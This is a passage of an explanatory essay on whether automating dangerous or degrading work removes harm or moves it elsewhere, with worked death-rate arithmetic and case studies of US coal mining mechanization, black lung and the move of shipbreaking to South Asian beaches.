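# Does Automating Degrading Work Remove the Harm or Relocate It?

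## What counts as degrading work, and where its harm can go

Mechanization replaces human effort with machines that people operate. Automation also replaces some of the human control or judgement. Employers, engineers and reformers often defend both on humanitarian grounds, arguing that the machines spare people harmful work. They have made this argument about coal mines, shipbreaking yards, garment factories, sewers and warehouses, and more recently about content moderation, which means checking whether posts on online platforms break the rules. The AI systems that take over such work depend on data annotation, in which people label, write, rate or record the material the systems learn from.

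Automating degrading work sometimes removes the harm, but it can also move the harm to another group, such as those who lost the job or those who now look after the machine. Relocated harm is easy to overlook because workplace statistics cover only the people still at work. Distinguishing removal from relocation requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### Dangerous, degrading and exploitative work

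Dangerous work injures, sickens or kills people, or carries a high risk of doing so. The usual measure is the hazard rate, the number of deaths, injuries or illnesses per worker per year. In logging, the standard example, the 2024 death rate was 110.4 per 100,000 full-time workers, against 3.3 for all workers, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. Work can be dangerous by this measure even if it is well paid and respected.

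Degrading work humiliates or stigmatizes the person who does it, even when it is fairly safe. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) concerns a man with dwarfism who earned his living by letting discotheque customers throw him short distances onto an air bed. He wore protective gear and wanted the work. French mayors banned the shows, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the bans, ruling that the spectacle affronted human dignity. Wackenheim, by then unemployed, replied that "dignity consists in having a job". The Committee rejected his complaint of discrimination.

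Exploitative work takes unfair advantage of the worker's weak position. The standard example is a sweatshop that pays very low wages to people with no better offer. Its workers may still be better off with the job than without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but the terms are unfair.

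A job can be dangerous, degrading and exploitative at once, and a machine may address only one of these. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) uses refuse collection as an example. American collectors suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate, and the public gives the job a prestige score of about 34 out of 100. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends trucks with a hydraulic arm that empties bins from the side, which would prevent back injuries and muscle strains. A single driver controls the arm with a joystick from the cab. The arm removes the lifting but does not itself raise the job's standing or wage. The driver also loses the workmates and variety of tasks that collectors say they enjoy, and spends the day monitored by cameras and sensors. Nakajima and colleagues expect these effects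 on the driver but did not measure them. Their employer, the Robotics and AI Institute, concludes that engineers should make jobs safer "without making them terrible in a different way".

### What roboticists mean by "dull, dirty, dangerous"

Roboticists commonly describe work that machines ought to take over as "dull, dirty, and dangerous". Nakajima and colleagues collected 919 peer-reviewed papers from 1980 to 2024 that use this phrase. Only 25 (2.7%) define any of the three words, and only 80 (8.7%) name a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Other papers give examples as loose as "home care" or "space exploration", which don't make clear what is supposed to be wrong with the work. One definition, "social roles that users may not be interested in taking on themselves", would cover most jobs.

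The survey leaves out books, company documents and government reports, and a paper that uses the phrase only in passing may not need to define it. But researchers usually use the phrase to justify building the robot. If they rarely state which job they mean or what is bad about it, few people can check whether the robot helped.

Social scientists have defined dull and dirty work more exactly. In the review by Nakajima and colleagues, dull work is repetitive and gives the worker little autonomy. Dirty work carries a taint, which may be physical (garbage, corpses), social (servility, or contact with people whom others shun) or moral (tasks that many people find sinful or deceitful). Dirty work in this sense is close to degrading work, but its stigma depends on onlookers, and the worker may not share their view. Ethnographers have found New York sanitation workers who take great pride in the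 job. Garment workers in Sri Lanka found meaning and company in factory work that, to their neighbours, made them immoral women. An engineer who relies on onlookers' opinions may automate work that the people doing it value.

Danger looks easier to establish because governments keep records of it, but Nakajima and colleagues warn that, by some estimates, up to 70% of occupational injuries are missing from administrative databases. That figure goes back to *An Estimate of the U.S. Government's Undercount of Nonfatal Occupational Injuries* (Leigh, Marcin and Miller, 2004). They modelled one US survey of employers and found that, depending on the assumptions, the survey missed between 0% and 70% of injuries at the private firms it covered. When they added workers whom the survey excluded by design, such as government employees and the self-employed, they estimated that it missed between 33%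 and 69% of all injuries.

*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a later review by Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), supports this. It gathered 20 American studies in which between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or to the compensation system. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different problems, from needlestick wounds to back pain. Low earners and workers from ethnic minorities faced more obstacles to reporting, and humanitarian claims are often about these workers.

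A constant undercount would leave trends intact, but a change in reporting can distort them. In 1986 US regulators began to fine companies heavily for bad injury records, and the fines fell most visibly on very large manufacturers. Leigh and colleagues note that between 1985 and 1988 the recorded rate at manufacturing plants with more than 2,500 workers rose from 4.4 to 10.5 cases per 100 employees, while the rate for all firms barely moved. The plants are very unlikely to have become twice as dangerous in three years. Similarly, if a machine arrives together with a new contractor who records a smaller share of injuries, the recorded rate can fall even if the work is no safer. Deaths are harder to hide than sprains, which is one reason the calculations below use deaths.

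### Tasks, jobs and workers

A task is a single piece of work, such as felling a tree. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does on an employer's terms. The worker is the person who does the job and goes on living after it ends. A machine assists a worker when it takes over a task but leaves them in the job, and replaces them when it takes over so much that the employer no longer needs them. The arm on the refuse truck assists the driver and replaces the rest of the crew.

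In one well-documented case, logging machines took over tree felling without shrinking the workforce. Bell (2002), in *Changes in logging injury rates associated with use of feller-bunchers*, followed 11 small companies in West Virginia that bought feller-bunchers, vehicles with an enclosed cab and an arm that grips a tree, cuts it and lays it down. Injury claims fell from 19.4 to 5.2 per 100 workers a year, and claims from workers struck by a tree, branch or other object fell from 10.1 to 1.9. The average company grew from 5.2 workers to 6.5. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same firms, Bell estimated that the old injury rate was 2.8 times the new one (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.5). Claims in the rest of the state's logging industry rose slightly over the same years, so a general trend towards safety does not explain the drop.

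Bell studied only eleven firms and had no data on other new equipment or on training, but figures from Washington State are consistent with Bell's findings. Bonauto, Wuellner and colleagues (2019), in *Injury Claim Rates in Logging*, report 46.4 claims per 100 full-time workers in non-mechanized logging there from 2005 to 2014, and 6.7 in mechanized logging. Some of that gap may come from the terrain, since hand crews can work on very steep slopes where feller-bunchers cannot.

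This is the strongest case for the humanitarian claim, but it leaves two questions open. Firms that grew after buying a machine may have taken contracts from hand crews, which then shrank, and Bell's before-and-after comparison would not show this. The remaining danger was also unevenly distributed among workers. According to *Injuries on Mechanized Logging Operations in the Southeastern United States*, the people most at risk on a fully mechanized site are those who repair the equipment and those who still use a chainsaw on trees the machine has not processed.

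### Where the harm can go

Harm can move to four groups of people:

- Displaced workers lose a job because a machine, or the reorganization that comes with it, removes the need for them. They escape the hazard and may meet poverty, illness or a worse job.
- Remaining workers still do the job, or what is left of it. They may be safer, like the loggers in their cabs, or they may get the tasks that the machine cannot do, at a faster pace and under closer watch.
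- Workers elsewhere may take on the hazard when production moves. *Temporal trends in occupational injuries treated in US emergency departments, 2012–2019* lists the transfer of manufacturing out of established economies among the likely reasons for falling US injury rates, next to mechanization and better safety practice.
- Some people build, train or supervise the machine. Nakajima and colleagues mention the technicians who steer driverless cars remotely when the software gets stuck, and the annotators and moderators behind AI products, most of whom the customer never hears about.

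We can call harm in one of these groups relocated only if we have some reason to think that the machine, or the change in the work around it, caused it. A factory in another country, for example, may already have been dangerous before the work was automated.

### Fewer workers or safer work

When deaths fall after a machine arrives, the fall can come from two places: fewer people do the job, or the job is safer for those who do it. Let N0 be the number of workers before the machine and N1 the number after, and let r0 and r1 be the yearly death rates per worker before and after. Deaths go from N0 × r0 to N1 × r1. Adding and subtracting N1 × r0 splits the difference:

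fall in deaths = (N0 − N1) × r0 + N1 × (r0 − r1)

The (N0 − N1) term counts the deaths avoided because fewer people do the job, and the (r0 − r1) term counts those avoided because the job became safer for the people who stayed.

A hypothetical mine has 1,000 workers, and 2 of them die each year. That rate, 200 per 100,000, is nearly twice the rate for American loggers. A machine then cuts the workforce to 300 and the death rate to 1 per 1,000, so deaths fall from 2.0 a year to 0.3. The smaller workforce accounts for 1.4 of the 1.7 fewer deaths (700 × 0.002), and safer work accounts for the other 0.3 (300 × 0.001). The owner can truthfully report that deaths are down by 85%, but the risk to each remaining worker has only halved.

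This split depends on the choice to value the 700 departures at the old death rate. If the mine had first become safer for all 1,000 workers and then dismissed 700 of them, safer work would account for 1.0 of the 1.7 and the smaller workforce for 0.7. The total is the same, but 0.7 deaths a year are counted under safer work instead of the smaller workforce. This overlap results from both changes together, because the 700 would also have been safer had they stayed. The formula above counts it under the smaller workforce, which suits a question about what the machine did for the people who kept the job.

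Losing their jobs can harm the 700 displaced workers enough to undo the gain. The 1.7 deaths avoided amount to about 2.4 per 1,000 of these workers. If job loss raises their annual death rate by that much, from whatever cause, the machine has saved no lives on balance.

This break-even point depends on how dangerous the job is. If a machine replaces every worker, the break-even point equals the job's previous death rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the rate of deaths at work among US truck drivers at 25.7 per 100,000, so if a machine replaced them all, about 0.26 extra deaths per 1,000 displaced drivers would cancel the gain to drivers, leaving aside other road users. The safer the job already is, the weaker the case for abolishing it to save workers' lives, and the more that case depends on how much job loss raises mortality. The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out lost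 wages and humiliation.

The formula also doesn't identify a cause. A death rate can drop because of a new law, and a workforce can shrink because demand fell. *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* found a gradual decline in work injuries and deaths between 2000 and 2014 and offers several explanations: safer practice, automation, tighter rules on who could claim compensation, and a manufacturing workforce that had shrunk by about 18%. Bell could say more about cause because the loggers without machines served as a comparison.

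### Deaths per tonne, deaths per worker, total deaths

Total deaths, deaths per worker and deaths per tonne are all common measures of danger, and one can fall while another rises. Total deaths equal the number of workers times deaths per worker. Deaths per tonne equal deaths per worker times the number of workers needed to produce a tonne, so a machine that raises output per worker lowers deaths per tonne even if no worker is safer.

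Suppose the 300 miners left in the example produce as much coal as the 1,000 did, but the machine raises dust and the death rate climbs from 2 to 3 per 1,000. Total deaths fall from 2.0 to 0.9, a 55% drop, and deaths per tonne fall by the same percentage. But each remaining miner's risk of death rises by 50%.

Real counts and rates diverge less. In the Northeast Herald's *Coal India says lowest fatalities of workmen registered in 2022*, the state-owned mining company reported that deaths had fallen by 31% in a year, from 29 to 20, and that deaths per million tonnes had fallen by 40%. The rate fell further than the count because output had grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) gives 4,836 deaths at work in the United States in 2015 and 5,070 in 2024, but the rate fell from 3.4 to 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers because more people were working.

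Someone deciding whether to take a job should look at deaths per worker. A health ministry has reason to care about total deaths. In 2024, truck driving killed 950 Americans and logging killed 51, although logging is more than four times as deadly per worker. Deaths per tonne are useful for comparing two ways of producing the same thing, but they are a poor measure of how much a machine helped the workforce.

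### Compared with what?

Every statement that a machine saved lives compares it with some other situation, the baseline. The usual one is the old job unchanged. Others are the old job made safe, and no job at all. In the example of the mine, where the machine leaves 300 workers at 1 death per 1,000, the choice decides the result:

| Baseline | Deaths at work in the baseline, per year | Deaths at work with the machine, per year | Difference the machine makes |
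|---|---|---|---|
| Old job unchanged, 1,000 workers | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 fewer |
| Old job made as safe as the new one, 1,000 workers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 fewer |
| No job | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 more |

Comparing the machine with a safe version of the job, rather than the unchanged job, lowers the break-even point for the 700 displaced workers from 2.4 extra deaths per 1,000 to 1.0. Defenders of a machine tend to compare it with the unchanged job, while critics compare it with the safe one. The critics' comparison is fair only if somebody would otherwise have made the job safe.

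Axelsson, in *The Mechanization of Logging Operations in Sweden*, found an accident frequency of 63 for chainsaw operators in 1990 and 17 for machine operators, which is 73% lower. But the frequency among chainsaw operators had itself fallen by 48% since 1970, so a comparison with the chainsaw logging of 1970 would have considerably overstated the effect of mechanization. NIOSH's *Mechanical Timber Harvesting Reduces Workers' Compensation Injury Claims in West Virginia* (2005) makes a stricter comparison, between companies that had all joined the same safety training programme. Those with feller-bunchers had less than half the injury claim rate of those without.

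Unemployment is the right baseline when the realistic alternative to the machine is a ban or a closure. Banning the hypothetical mine would prevent the 0.3 deaths a year that remain with the machine, but it would put 1,000 people out of work instead of 700. The machine therefore does better than the ban if displacement causes more than 1 extra death a year per 1,000 people displaced. No such calculation is possible for degrading work. France held that its ban protected Wackenheim's dignity, and compared the shows with a life in which nobody threw him, while Wackenheim compared them with the unemployment he faced after the ban.

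## Coal mining: loading machines, lost jobs and black lung

The US government has counted coal miners and their fatal accidents every year since 1900, so coal offers an unusually complete test of the humanitarian claim. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* lists 643 deaths among 483,239 miners in 1950 and 8 among 62,246 in 2025. A miner's yearly risk of dying in an accident fell by about 90%. Machines account for some of the decline, though less than the totals suggest. They also put hundreds of thousands of people out of work and raised dust that still kills miners through lung disease, and the accident count excludes those deaths.

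### How the machines changed the work

To mine coal by hand, a miner cut a slot under the seam with a pick, drilled holes in the coal above the slot, blasted the coal down and shovelled it into a car. By 1900 machines could cut the slot, according to *Coal Mine Mechanization*, an article in e-WV, the online encyclopedia of West Virginia. Miners still drilled, blasted and loaded by hand, and because the operators depended on those skills, the miners kept much of their independence at the coal face. The work was still dangerous, because rock fell from the roof and dust from the new cutting machines made explosions more likely.

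Four later inventions took over the rest of the job:

- The mobile loading machine, which appeared in the 1920s and spread widely by the late 1940s, replaced the shovel. It turned skilled loaders into hourly workers on a machine crew under a foreman.
- The roof bolt, a steel rod that pins layers of rock together, replaced timber props by the 1950s. It guards against roof falls and clears the way for machinery, but the person who drills the hole stands close to the rock dust.
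- The continuous miner tears coal from the face with a rotating drum and loads it in the same operation. It does away with the blasting, and its operator works near the source of the dust.
- Longwall equipment, popular in the United States from the 1970s, shears coal from a whole panel onto a conveyor that advances automatically. e-WV credits it with ten times the coal from half the workers.

Each machine therefore removed a recognized danger or a heavy task, and most of them also produced more dust than the tools they replaced.

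### The 1950 agreement

Many miners resisted the machines, but John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers of America, did not. He saw that coal was losing customers to oil. The railroads alone burned almost 20% less coal in 1950 than the year before. *Mechanization Agreement* (David, 2024) explains that Lewis concluded in the late 1940s that only mechanized mines could pay high wages, and that this justified the lost jobs. He expected the marginal mines to close and the large ones to grow stronger.

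The big operators formed a single bargaining association, which signed a national contract with the union in 1950. The union would not oppose machines, and in return its members would get a share of the proceeds, partly as wages and partly through a royalty on coal. The royalty, 30 cents a ton in 1950 and 40 cents from 1952, paid for pensions and medical care through the union's Welfare and Retirement Fund. The fund earned as much from a ton loaded by machine as from a ton loaded by hand, so its income depended on how much coal the industry dug, not on how many miners it employed.

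This bargain mostly benefited people other than those it harmed. Lewis could reply that the old jobs would have disappeared even without the machines, because hand-loaded coal could not compete with oil, but the employment figures only partly support that claim.

### Who lost the jobs

Between 1950 and 1960 the number of miners fell from 483,239 to 189,679. Output fell too, from 562 million to 435 million short tons (a short ton is 907 kg), according to MSHA's *Historical Data 1931*. If output per miner had stayed at its 1950 level, mines would still have needed about 374,000 miners in 1960. By this estimate, weaker demand accounts for roughly 109,000 of the lost jobs and higher output per miner for the other 184,000.

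This split between falling demand and rising output per miner is rough, because some of the rise in output came from closing inefficient mines and digging more coal at the surface. The machines also made coal cheaper, which slowed its losses to oil and probably saved some jobs. Over a longer period, though, demand explains very little of the job loss, since the industry produced 8% more coal in 1970 than in 1950 with 70% fewer miners.

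McDowell County, in southern West Virginia, was among the worst affected places. Its population fell by almost half, from 98,887 in 1950 to 71,359 in 1960 and 50,666 in 1970, while the state as a whole lost about 13%. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy told voters that McDowell was mining more coal than ever while its people lived on surplus food, because machines were doing men's jobs. The first family to receive food stamps under the 1961 pilot programme came from the county.

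Many of those who left went to industrial cities such as Detroit, Cleveland and Chicago. The National Coal Heritage Area Commission's *End of an Era* describes how families abandoned their houses and busy towns emptied. At Nellis, in Boone County, the company closed the mine and sold the town to a real estate firm, which sold the houses to the miners. Shops and services in towns the companies did not own also lost their customers. This harmed people who had never worked underground and who are not included in counts of displaced workers.

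Black miners lost their jobs first. Ronald L. Lewis's *Black Coal Miners in America* (1987) attributes this to two causes. Employers had concentrated Black miners in hand loading, which the loading machine abolished, and then gave most of the new machine jobs to white men. The concentration in hand loading would have hurt Black miners even if employers had filled the machine jobs fairly, but the machine did not require employers to favor white men.

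Population counts show that people left, but not how they fared. The evidence on earnings and health is much better for later groups of displaced miners, including those in Britain and Germany.

### Did the mines become safer?

The table below combines MSHA's yearly counts into decades. The output figures up to 1970 also come from MSHA. Later ones come from federal energy statistics of the kind that the National Mining Association republishes in *U.S. Coal Production Trends* (2025).

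| Period | Miners, yearly average | Accident deaths, yearly average | Deaths per 1,000 miners a year | Output in first year (million short tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s | 494,000 | 1,165 | 2.36 | 513 |
| 1950s | 316,000 | 483 | 1.53 | 562 |
| 1960s | 153,000 | 266 | 1.74 | 435 |
| 1970s | 198,000 | 155 | 0.78 | 610 |
| 1980s | 204,000 | 94 | 0.46 | 830 |
| 1990s | 139,000 | 45 | 0.33 | 1,029 |
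| 2000s | 118,000 | 32 | 0.27 | 1,074 |
| 2010s | 109,000 | 18 | 0.17 | 1,084 |
| 2020–25 | 65,000 | 9 | 0.14 | 535 |

Total deaths fell in every period, but the risk to each miner was higher in the 1960s than in the 1950s, after the industry had shed most of its hand loaders. Deaths fell by 318 between 1950 and 1960, from 643 to 325, entirely because there were fewer miners. By the method used earlier for the hypothetical mine, the smaller workforce accounts for 391 fewer deaths, and the higher death rate among the remaining miners accounts for 73 more.

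The evidence from the 1940s is more favorable to mechanization. Deaths per 1,000 miners fell from 2.6 in 1940 to 1.3 in 1950, as loading machines spread and mines installed their first roof bolts. But federal inspectors also gained the right to enter mines in 1941, and these yearly figures cannot separate the effect of inspection from that of the new equipment.

In 1950 deaths per miner and deaths per ton moved in opposite directions, as they did in the hypothetical mine. Deaths rose by 10% that year, from 585 to 643. The number of miners hardly changed, so deaths per miner also rose by 10%. But output grew by 17%, so deaths per million short tons fell from 1.22 to 1.14.

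The risk can also be measured per day worked, and by a rough calculation it was about the same in 1950 as in 1949. Strikes and short weeks had kept many mines idle in 1949, and the average miner worked roughly 12% more days in 1950. Output per day of work rose by only about 5% that year at the bituminous mines, which produced most of the country's coal, so most of the extra coal must have come from extra days underground. Longer working years may also explain some of the higher rate in the 1960s.

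The risk of death fell fastest after 1969. In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and a year later Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which brought frequent inspections and mandatory fines. The death rate fell from 0.85 per million hours worked in 1969 (Moyer, 1973, *IC 8599 Injury Experience in Coal Mining, 1969*) to 0.46 in 1973 (federal table, *Injury experience and worktime data at all coal mines*). Deaths fell during the 1970s even though the number of miners grew, so a shrinking workforce cannot explain the drop.

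Two other changes make the law look slightly more effective than it was. The official count began including office workers in 1973, which lowered the death rate. Surface mining, which is safer than underground mining, also grew from 39% of output in 1969 to 49% in 1973. But even if surface mines had no deaths, a shift of that size would have cut the death rate by only about a sixth, and the rate fell by almost half. Most of the machines had been in place for years by then, so the law is the most likely main cause.

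Medical care could also have reduced deaths without making the work safer, because an injured miner who survives is not counted as a death. The union's fund opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia in the mid-1950s. Any effect on deaths was too small to see in the national rate, which was 1.6 per 1,000 miners in both 1955 and 1958. The hospitals may still have done a great deal for miners with crushed limbs or broken backs, whose recovery death rates do not measure.

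### What happened to the crews

Miners who kept their jobs also lost some control over their work. In West Virginia, they now worked under a foreman for an hourly wage. In Britain, the psychologist Eric Trist and the former miner Ken Bamforth studied the change more closely in longwall mining for the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Their 1951 paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, is the founding text of sociotechnical systems theory, according to Psych Safety's summary of the same name. The theory holds that a workplace's performance depends on how well its machinery and working groups fit together, so an employer should design both at once.

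Under the older method, two or three men worked a short stretch of coal. They chose their own partners, did every task from cutting to loading and shared the pay. They needed little supervision, and a man who knew his partners well could rely on them in the dark when the roof began to move.

The mechanized longwall replaced these small teams with about 40 men spread over three shifts and a face nearly 200 yards long. The first shift undercut the coal and bored holes for the explosives. The second moved the conveyor forward and extended the roadways, and the third shovelled the coal onto the conveyor. Each man had one task and a rate of pay for it. If the first shift cut badly, the third had to deal with the result after the men responsible had gone home. Trist and Bamforth described miners who blamed one another, stayed away from work, suffered stress-related illness and settled for low output.

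Their evidence came mainly from long contact with about twenty miners and from Bamforth's own years at the face. They had no comparison group, so they could not measure how much illness or absence the new system caused. But they did identify the way managers divided the work around the cutter and the conveyor as a cause distinct from the equipment. That division of work had changed the most, while men on these faces still shovelled by hand.

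Later research supports that reading. Wellcome Collection's *National Coal Board (NCB)* describes an eight-year Tavistock project in the 1950s on the move from conventional to "composite" longwall working. In a composite team, every man learned several tasks, and each shift continued from where the last had stopped. The team organized itself and split a single pay packet equally. Miners could work a longwall this way without giving up the older kind of cooperation. British face teams kept much of their autonomy through several changes of machinery, then lost it when full automation arrived together with surveillance systems.

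### Black lung

Black lung is the common name for the lung diseases that coal mine dust causes, chiefly coal workers' pneumoconiosis. In an interview for *As black lung surges in Appalachia, Trump administration halts enforcement* (Frazier, 2026), the reporter Howard Berkes explains that dust lodges in the lungs, which respond by forming scar tissue. The lungs cannot expel silica, the dust from cutting rock, so the scarring continues until the miner struggles to breathe. No treatment cures the disease, and it can get worse after a miner has left the industry, so a displaced miner does not necessarily escape it.

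The loading machines of the 1950s raised more dust than shovels had, and mine operators were still using ventilation designed for less dust. Doctors had described lung disease in miners in the 19th century, so the National Coal Heritage Area Commission goes too far in dating the start of black lung in West Virginia to this change. But the extra dust would certainly have made the disease worse.

The 1969 law limited dust and gave miners access to regular chest X-rays. Deaths from black lung fell for a long time. *Coal Workers’ Pneumoconiosis–Associated Deaths* (Mazurek, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) cites 1,002 deaths in 1999 and 305 in 2018, then reports an increase from 370 in 2020 to 462 in 2023.

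Over those last four years, death certificates listed black lung for 1,754 people, while accidents killed 36 miners. The two totals are not directly comparable, because most of the 1,754 were over 65 and had breathed the dust decades earlier, when the industry employed far more people, and the disease was the underlying cause of death in only 576 cases. Even so, 576 is 16 times the number of accident deaths, so a death rate based on accidents alone leaves out most of the harm coal mining does.

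Among long-serving Appalachian miners still at work, black lung is more common than at any time since 1978. *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (Payne, 2026) covers new NIOSH data on miners in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia with at least 25 years underground. NIOSH screened 280 of them over five years and found the disease in 91, or 32.5%, up from the 20.6% it reported in 2018. With 280 people, chance alone could move the result by five or six percentage points, about half the increase. However, miners choose whether to be screened, and those with symptoms may be more likely to take part, or less likely if they fear their employer will find out.

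The industry now employs about a quarter as many people as in 1978, so the same rate of black lung means far fewer sick miners. Mechanization has reduced the total amount of disease by reducing the number of people exposed, but the risk for a veteran miner in central Appalachia has returned to its earlier level.

#### The machine or the rock?

Miners who work closest to the cutting are the most likely to develop black lung. Myers, Blackley and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of pneumoconiosis by dusty job type among underground coal miners*, analysed X-rays and job histories from 30,319 working underground miners who took part in federal screening between 1991 and 2024. Of those who had ever operated a continuous miner, 8.4% had black lung, against 3.5% of those who had not. Adjusted for years underground, the operators' rate was 1.8 times that of other miners (95% confidence interval 1.6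 to 2.0), and their rate of progressive massive fibrosis, the most severe form, was 3.0 times as high (2.3 to 4.0). For roof bolters, both rates were 1.4 times those of other miners.

These comparisons include only workers in mechanized mines, so they do not show whether machine operators are worse off than hand loaders were. The study also left out retired miners, many of whom are sicker than those still working.

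The differences between regions suggest that the machine is only part of the cause. Black lung affected 14.3% of continuous miner operators in central Appalachia and 2.3% of those in the rest of the country. The Appalachian operators had spent longer underground on average, but their rate was still about five times as high after adjusting for that. Myers and colleagues point to thin seams as one likely reason. Where the coal is thin, the machine has to cut the rock above and below it, and in Appalachia that rock is rich in silica. Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline (2026) add in *Who Pays the Price?*, a report by mine safety advocates, that miners are reaching thinner seams as the better coal runs out.

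Hand loaders with picks had little reason to mine seams that required cutting through so much rock. The continuous miner made these seams profitable. This is a clear case of relocated harm, because the machine ended the loader's blasting and shovelling but exposed its operator to more dust from these seams.

### The silica rule

Regulators can limit this dust without returning to hand loading. In 2024 MSHA issued a rule limiting silica to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over a full shift, for all miners. That was half the level it had previously allowed in coal mines. The rule relied mainly on engineering controls such as better ventilation, so that miners would not have to depend on masks.

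Coal operators have not yet had to comply with the silica dust rule, according to Harvard EELP's *DOL Delayed Compliance Deadline Indefinitely for Rule Reducing Miners’ Silica Dust Exposure* (2026). MSHA first moved the deadline for coal mines from April to August 2025. A federal appeals court then suspended the deadlines while it considered a challenge from industry groups, and in April 2026 MSHA postponed compliance indefinitely. The older dust standards remain in force.

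On November 10, 2026, MSHA proposed a revised silica dust rule. It would keep the 50-microgram limit but change the requirements for monitoring, respirators, medical checks and record keeping, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. MSHA says the changes would protect miners better.

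Campaigners disagree, and they object more to how the limit would be enforced than to the limit itself. Writing for the environmental group Appalachian Voices, Radmacher (2026) says in *Trump-Vance admin’s proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections* that the proposal adds a 21% margin of error to the limit. If inspectors applied that margin in full, they would act only above about 60 micrograms. Only samples that MSHA itself collects would count as evidence, and the group argues that the agency has lost too many staff to collect enough.

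Many miners already regret risking their health for good pay, and now they also face the delay. In *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections*, Myers (2026) spoke to John Robinson, a former Virginia miner who once thought the money was worth the risk. He was diagnosed with black lung at 47.

Perkins and colleagues cite a projected cost to the coal industry of $8.2 million a year for the 2024 rule, or about 1.6 cents for each of the 512 million short tons that American mines produced that year. The estimate could be too low, but even ten times that amount would be only 16 cents a ton. A mechanized mine with much less silica in the air is therefore a realistic alternative, and a fairer standard for judging today's mines than the hand-loading pits of the 1940s.

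## Shipbreaking: from mechanized docks to beaches, and partly back

Shipbreaking, the trade of cutting up old ships for their steel, moved from machines to hand labour, the opposite of what happened in coal mining. From the late 1980s, workers with gas torches on South Asian beaches took the business from yards with quays and cranes. Breakers dismantled 321 large ships worldwide in 2025, 214 of them in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, according to *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026) by NGO Shipbreaking Platform, a coalition that campaigns against breaking ships on beaches. Shipbreaking tests the humanitarian claim in reverse by showing what happens to a hazard when machines are removed. New safety rules have since brought back a few of the machines.

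### How to take a ship apart

On a beach, the crew runs the ship aground at high speed and high tide. Workers cut the hull into slices, which a winch drags above the high-water line. *From Shipbreaking to Ship Recycling* (Terao, 2011) describes a process in which the winch is almost the only machine. Ahmed (2021) describes barefoot workers on the wet mud using chisels, hammers and wrenches. An expert told the German broadcaster DW that the yards cannot use cranes on a beached ship, so the cut steel falls.

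In a yard with a berth, the ship floats beside a quay and cranes do the lifting. Taiwan Review's *Shipbreaker to the world* (1973) describes this method at Kaohsiung, then the world's busiest shipbreaking port. A ship of 4,000 tons needed two cranes and one of 8,000 tons needed four. Torch cutters freed deck plates of 12 to 15 square metres, working downwards in an order that kept the ship balanced, and the cranes loaded the plates onto trucks. The port still needed up to 6,000 workers. Mechanization has gone much further at the Galloo yard in Ghent, Belgium, where machines do nearly everything and only five or six workers do the actual breaking, according to *New rules may not change dirty and deadly ship recycling business* (Guy, 2025).

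Cranes remove one of the worst dangers of beach shipbreaking because they can lower steel that would otherwise drop, but they can also cause accidents. IANS's *Rising accident rate exposes Bangladesh claim of 'green' shipbreaking yards* (2026) lists crane and wire failures among the main causes of recent accidents in Bangladesh, along with falling steel and gas explosions.

A hard floor gives a crane firm ground and lets the yard collect oil that would otherwise soak into the sand, but it doesn't protect workers from fumes. At PHP, the most modern yard in the Bangladeshi port of Chattogram (Chittagong), Guy saw cranes, a concrete platform and workers in helmets and visors, but not the masks that European workers wear against metal dust. The yard also has nowhere to send its asbestos, because Bangladesh has no plant for hazardous waste, so PHP seals it in cement and expects to run out of storage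 space in six or seven years.

Gas testing shows whether the air in a tank is safe before anyone enters it or lights a torch. The result holds only for that tank at that moment, since gas can build up again from whatever remains inside. Testing also does not protect workers from asbestos, which they have to strip out by hand even at Ghent, according to Reuters' *Cleaning up shipbreaking*.

### From Europe to Taiwan to South Asia

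Shipbreaking still used machinery when it first moved to Asia. Terao found in Lloyd's Register data that Japan and Taiwan were already breaking more ships than any other country in 1967. Taiwan, whose yards had quays and cranes, led the world from 1968 to 1988. This doesn't fit well with the usual account, repeated in GRID-Arendal's *Ship breaking in Asia*, in which skilled Europeans broke ships in mechanized docks until about 1970, when the cost of safety rules drove the industry to barefoot workers in Asia.

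The switch to beaches came abruptly, about twenty years later. *The Ship Breaking and Recycling Industry in Bangladesh and Pakistan* (Sarraf, Stuer-Lauridsen and colleagues, 2010), a World Bank study, reproduces Japanese figures by country. Taiwan broke 7.8 million gross tons (a measure of ships' internal volume) in 1985, about a third of the world total, and almost nothing in 1990. Over the same period, worldwide shipbreaking shrank by more than 90% because owners were keeping their ships. When the supply recovered in the 1990s, most of the ships went to South Asia.

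#### Four explanations

Low wages are the most common explanation for where shipbreaking moved. They explain why nobody breaks ships by hand in Europe, but not why the ships went to Bangladesh rather than to some other poor country. Taiwan Review credited low wages with bringing the business to Kaohsiung from Japan and Hong Kong, and local breakers already expected to lose it one day to a poorer country. But Sarraf and colleagues calculated that labour took only 2% of a Bangladeshi breaker's revenue from a typical tanker in 2009, while profit took 16%. Doubling every wage would have taken another 2% of revenue, so small differences in pay between poor countries can't have mattered much. Paying ten times as much would have taken another 18% and turned the profit into a loss.

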